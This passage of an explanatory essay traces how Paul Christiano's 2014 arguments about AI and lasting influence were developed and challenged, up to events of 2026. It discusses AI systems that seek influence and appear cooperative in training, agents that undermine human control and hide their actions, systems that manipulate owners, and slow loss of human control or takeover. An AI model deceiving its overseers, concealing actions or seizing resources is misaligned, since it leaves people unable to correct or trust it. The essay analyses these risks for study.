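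Thompson also asked why it would matter who owned the robots if everybody's material needs were met. According to *Dos Capital*, Patel later stressed that he objected to the inequality itself. He thought it would be hard to justify letting the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page own whole galaxies, even if everyone had an income of $10 million a year. This objection explains why ownership might still matter, but gives no reason to think today's property rights would last.

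Mowshowitz agreed that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows "very obviously" from their assumptions, but he objected to the assumptions, especially that humans would keep most of the capital and that others would respect their claims however large those became. He noted that wealthy groups without power have often had their property taken. An owner who contributes nothing to production or defence depends entirely on the goodwill of the people who do.

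The objection is more damaging to Trammell and Patel than to Christiano. They forecast that particular people, the richest and most patient investors at the time of the transition, will own nearly everything. Christiano's model is about which values resources serve, whoever legally owns them. If an army seizes all the robots, the owners lose their shares, but the robots now serve the values that guide the army and may go on serving them. Weak property rights could change who wins, or delay the point at which shares of resources stop changing, without preventing that point from being reached.

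### Can values be preserved?

Influence can become fixed in Christiano's sense only if the values that control resources last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argued that an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Christiano's crystallization of influence would be one example of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain possible.

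Storing the values is the easiest part. A computer can keep several copies of the data and use the majority to repair any copy that differs. Suppose each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With five, it will be wrong about once in 100 million. An earthquake or a fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

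A written record may not settle what to do in a new situation, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology invented since. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds instead, either software copies of human brains or AI systems that have learned the values in great detail. When a difficult question arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask for its judgment. It could also brief several copies in different ways and see whether they agreed. For routine work, it could often reset its AI systems to a version it had already tested.

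Error correction protects an AI system's data from damage, but the system's values could still change through learning, even if every computation worked correctly. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world. If the same is true of AI systems, new experiences might gradually change what they want. Resets reduce this risk, but even a fresh copy has to learn something about the present before it can judge a new problem, and what it learns might change its values.

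An institution worried enough about drift could refuse to consider arguments that might change its values, or even stop progress in philosophy or technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within if it wanted to. They were less sure of this than of the argument about storage, because they could not identify and rule out every possible cause of drift. They also said that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, but they expected that to change with enough time and effort.

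*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what is feasible and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution. Its strongest claims also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set one up and give it the means to defend itself. Christiano's model has no such institution, only many owners who each try to keep their share.

That difference matters because preserving values can be inefficient. A dominant institution can still reset its managers, test them constantly and avoid risky ideas, since it has no serious rivals. An owner who did the same in a competitive economy might lose ground to others who let their AI systems learn freely. The owners most determined to preserve their values could then hold a shrinking share of the world's resources.

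Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a way for values to stabilise without a dominant institution. Technology would have to stop changing, people would have to stop dying of old age, and owners would have to be able to give AI systems any goal cheaply and reliably. AI systems would also have to be equally good at gaining resources whatever their goals were, so that no set of values had a competitive advantage. The three writers considered this combination "not very unlikely".

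Longer lives might do less to fix the distribution of wealth and influence in place than Christiano's point about dying owners suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. But the economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

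## How influence could pass to the values of AI systems

In Christiano's model, shares of influence stay fixed only if owners can choose their AI systems' values. His third impact, from the August post, concerns a world where owners can't do this or don't make the effort.

### From human wishes to other goals

Most things that change the world, such as asteroids, shifting continents and discarded bottles, have no aim. People, however, want things, such as prosperous children, and act to get them. Christiano thought such deliberate action had mattered more and more as human abilities grew. He took that as a reason for optimism that, if humanity survives, the world will end up roughly as people want it.

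Goals that humans don't share might gain influence through companies. It would be surprising today if PepsiCo controlled 30% of the world's resources and used them for a corporate mission that no human cared about, because the people who work there are legally bound to serve other people. But if AI systems ran the company, they might pursue profit for its own sake. PepsiCo could then keep selling useful products while spending its earnings on a goal that humans find worthless. Society might insist that AI managers seek profit only where this benefits people, but Christiano thought that sounded complicated and made no confident prediction.

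He also doubted that people could keep managing such an economy themselves. In his example, some fraction of the world's 7 billion people supervise machines that do the work of 7 trillion office workers, and later of 70 trillion. If one person in ten were a manager, each would at first oversee the equivalent of 10,000 workers, with less than three seconds of an eight-hour day for each.

People wouldn't necessarily lose control just because AI systems outnumbered them. The head of a company with 100,000 employees manages a dozen people, who manage others. AI systems could fill the middle ranks in the same way if they faithfully passed on what the people at the top wanted. But Christiano expected machines to plan and decide much better than humans, so the people at the top might be unable to tell whether the systems were doing so. On AXRP in 2021, he explained that people could not simply undo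 the arrangement later, because once they have delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI workers, they have nobody else to do it, and the workers could stop them.

Christiano also didn't expect much resistance to this shift. He thought most people don't care whether the agents holding resources share their long-term values. He also thought AI systems could make a plausible case that they deserve the same moral standing as humans, and that an increasingly tolerant society would hesitate to take away their property or deny them rights. In his May post, he saw a good chance that AI systems would win political representation in at least some states, since denying it to them completely would take a surprisingly oppressive regime.

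Christiano offered no evidence for the claim about indifference. It is plausible for values that will matter in a thousand years, but people who have lost their wages may object to rich machines for more immediate reasons. He made a stronger case against expecting tolerance in return. Human tolerance is one of our own preferences, and he saw no more reason to expect AI systems to share it automatically than to expect bacteria or corporations to.

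### How alien values could become permanent

The simple accumulation model connects the two posts because it describes how shares of resources persist, whatever values those resources serve. If owners can set their AI systems' values, the existing distribution persists. If they can't, the same reinvestment preserves whatever values the AI systems happen to have.

Owners could lose most of their control through small annual losses. If 1% of the resources still serving human values passed to AI systems with alien values each year, and none came back, half of all resources would serve alien values after 69 years and 90% after about 230. Among humans, resources tend to move both toward and away from a given set of values, as when one heir sells off a charitable endowment and another founds a new one, but AI systems might never give anything back.

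Alien values would last only if AI systems could control their successors' values, even though humans could not control the values of AI systems. Christiano's wording in May allowed for this, since he wrote that "owners or predecessors" might determine a machine's values. An AI system could copy itself, or might understand its own design better than its makers did. If it could do neither, its successors' values would drift from its own, and influence would never become fixed.

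Christiano connected this outcome with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of the ways humanity could lose its future, which includes sudden "bangs" and slow "whimpers". In a whimper, people could permanently lose most of what the future might have offered without any disaster, while the economy kept growing.

### Where the alien values would come from

Christiano returned to the whimper scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019) and explained more fully how AI systems might acquire such values. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it favours goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to measure whether an advertisement won a vote than whether it helped the voter choose well, and easier to reduce reported crimes than actual ones. As AI becomes more powerful, police forces might suppress complaints instead of crime. Investors might own ever more profitable companies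 while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was changing the world. In the terms of Christiano's 2014 arguments, the investors would keep the title to their resources, but other values would control how those resources were used.

For a while, people would notice and fix some of these problems. But they would also be getting richer, experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and any country that slowed down would fall behind. Christiano expected today's human values to become one force among many, and not a particularly strong one.

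The post also describes a sudden failure, or "bang", which the 2014 posts did not. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence, and selecting systems that seem cooperative would favor those best at appearing cooperative. They might behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems would fail at once and people could not recover. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

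### Does an equal share bring equal influence?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019), Christiano examined a more hopeful case, in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1%. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future. They could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI.

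The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI uses, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that gains it as much flexible influence. If the AI invests in solar power to pay for paperclips (the standard example of a worthless goal), a human group can have its own AI make the same investment and keep the money. This is called "strategy-stealing", a term from game theory, but it doesn't require spying.

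Christiano thought the assumption was not strictly true but close enough to be useful, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. The most important was that alignment could fail. If every capable AI wants paperclips, only someone who also wants paperclips can use one. Threats are another problem, because a group with 1% of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, while the holders of the other 99% would have no use for the same threat.

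People also want to enjoy some of their wealth. If the AI has 1 unit of wealth and humans have 99, but the AI devotes everything to long-run influence and humans devote only a tenth, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano considered this a one-time loss, because the patient humans and the AI should keep pace with each other after the spenders have spent their share. He added that a majority could tax savers, or could stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it.

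Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, objected in the comments that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He also saw a conflict between control and competitiveness. An AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, while an unaligned AI is free of this limit and can follow plans too subtle for any human to understand.

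Christiano replied that the user would not have to understand each plan, because an AI told to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" could search for strategies as well as any rival. This answers part of the objection, but the AI still has to know what staying in control means when its user can't check. Christiano also conceded that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would closely resemble the indifference he had predicted in 2014.

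Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, raised a deeper doubt in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He accepted that human labour would become uncompetitive, but noted that human values might still compete if AI systems worked to promote them. He then asked whether some values have an advantage even when everyone has solved alignment. His example was a "locust" that wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even paperclips, would not copy that strategy, and they could not reach an agreement with the locusts to stop because locusts want to burn galaxies.

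Less exotic values could also have an advantage, since an agent without scruples can lie and one that never stops to reflect can move faster. The importance of the locusts depends on physics nobody knows yet. A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, in which case locusts could not easily take what others held. Carlsmith thought the best futures would probably require limits on competition, but he found the power needed to enforce them frightening.

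### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson answered *What failure looks like* in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied what happens when someone hires an agent who knows more than they do. The agent can usually keep some extra income, called agency rent, and the employer gets somewhat less than they wanted. Hanson saw nothing in this research to suggest that the problem becomes catastrophic as agents get smarter. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses they predict are modest. He suspected, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would do better with clever ones.

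The example is less reassuring than it looks, because a protector can seize power for himself. In 1483, Richard took the throne from his twelve-year-old nephew, Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect. Models of agency usually assume that contracts hold and that the employer can dismiss the agent. Christiano worried that AI systems might become strong enough to make both assumptions false.

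Hanson accepted that AI systems might earn income, save it and eventually own most capital. He called this a well-known concern but wrote that it "isn't Christiano's fear". That is a fair reading of the 2019 post, but Christiano had raised this possibility in May 2014. Even if agency rents are modest, that does little to rebut the earlier argument. If AI managers kept and saved rents worth 1% of their owners' wealth each year, the losses could add up as in the calculation above.

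### Losing influence without losing control of any machine

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. Governments, for example, need taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did nearly all the work, every government could become less responsive for the same reason.

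Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. If a government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can still buy food, but the state gains power over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence over what happens. In the worst outcome, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

The PepsiCo in Christiano's example had goals of its own, whereas these AI systems may all do exactly what they're told. If they do, it is less clear why the resources would stop serving their owners' values. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would cause this by forcing firms and states to do whatever keeps them ahead. That is convincing for a company with thin margins. But an owner whose wealth grows by 30% a year could spend a third of the gain on other things and still grow by 20%, so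 competition would gradually reduce the owner's share without dictating every use of it.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite the researcher Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This counts against the accumulation model, and a similar upheaval could redistribute influence before it became fixed, as Christiano had warned. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, questions their assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence, since a society in that much trouble might not keep its chip factories running.

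### Would a superintelligence trade?

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He modelled a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans but wants their zinc to make paperclips. It trades with humans if they can punish theft. If they can't punish theft but can flee to a rival superintelligence, it takes only part of what they have. If it has no rivals but is patient enough, it taxes people instead of taking everything they have, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards.

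Call the first year's gain from stealing everything S, the gain in each later year s, and the yearly gain from taxing T. The superintelligence prefers to tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the value it places on a unit of zinc next year compared with one today. Suppose stealing yields 100 units now and 20 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 50 every year. Taxing is better if δ is at least 0.625. Thompson expects a machine that can live indefinitely to be far more patient than that.

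In Christiano's bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal, and a reasonably patient superintelligence will pay them in advance to produce more. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can neither punish the superintelligence nor escape it, and that it is impatient.

This assumes that human output is worth having. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, so the limits that apply to wages after full automation apply here too. If machines could mine more zinc using the land and energy that people live on, a patient superintelligence would want the land. Even if Thompson is right and people survive, the superintelligence would decide how most of the world's resources were used, so alien values would still shape the future, as in Christiano's "whimper" scenario.

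### Evidence from 2026

Christiano's prediction that AI systems would argue as persuasively as humans has come true, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported four experiments with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. It also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

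The AI's advantage came mainly from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The experiments did not test whether an AI could persuade people to grant it rights. People might be more wary in that case because the AI would have an interest in the answer.

The question of AI systems' moral standing now affects company policy. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on abusive or cruel behaviour towards its Claude models, which took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) described a backlash and a debate over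 whether people should treat software like a person.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, considers it dangerous to protect model welfare. He argues that teaching models that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. His concern resembles Christiano's worry that sympathy for AI could make people reluctant to restrain it. But a rule against pointless cruelty doesn't give Claude property or a vote, and the dispute it caused suggests that society is less ready to side with machines than Christiano expected.

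Christiano's view of the danger has since changed. In September 2026, in a *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, he explained why he now feared a loss of control "in the very near term". He thought AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that algorithms could then advance more in six months than they had in nearly a decade before. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and he thought recent incidents showed that this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done.

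Christiano estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were rough personal judgments. The two figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. In 2014 he had expected gradual change that left time to respond. In both scenarios, AI systems would gain influence and use it for goals people did not choose, but this might now happen inside a few companies before AI has taken over most work in the economy.

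Christiano wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, and that the industry was not on track. Others have asked for something similar. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government have the power to block risky training.

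These proposals fit his 2014 view that this was the impact people were most likely to coordinate against. But that view assumed that regulating machines' goals would barely slow growth. Nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI reliable goals, so the proposals would slow AI development itself, which means giving up some of the growth he thought people would refuse to sacrifice.
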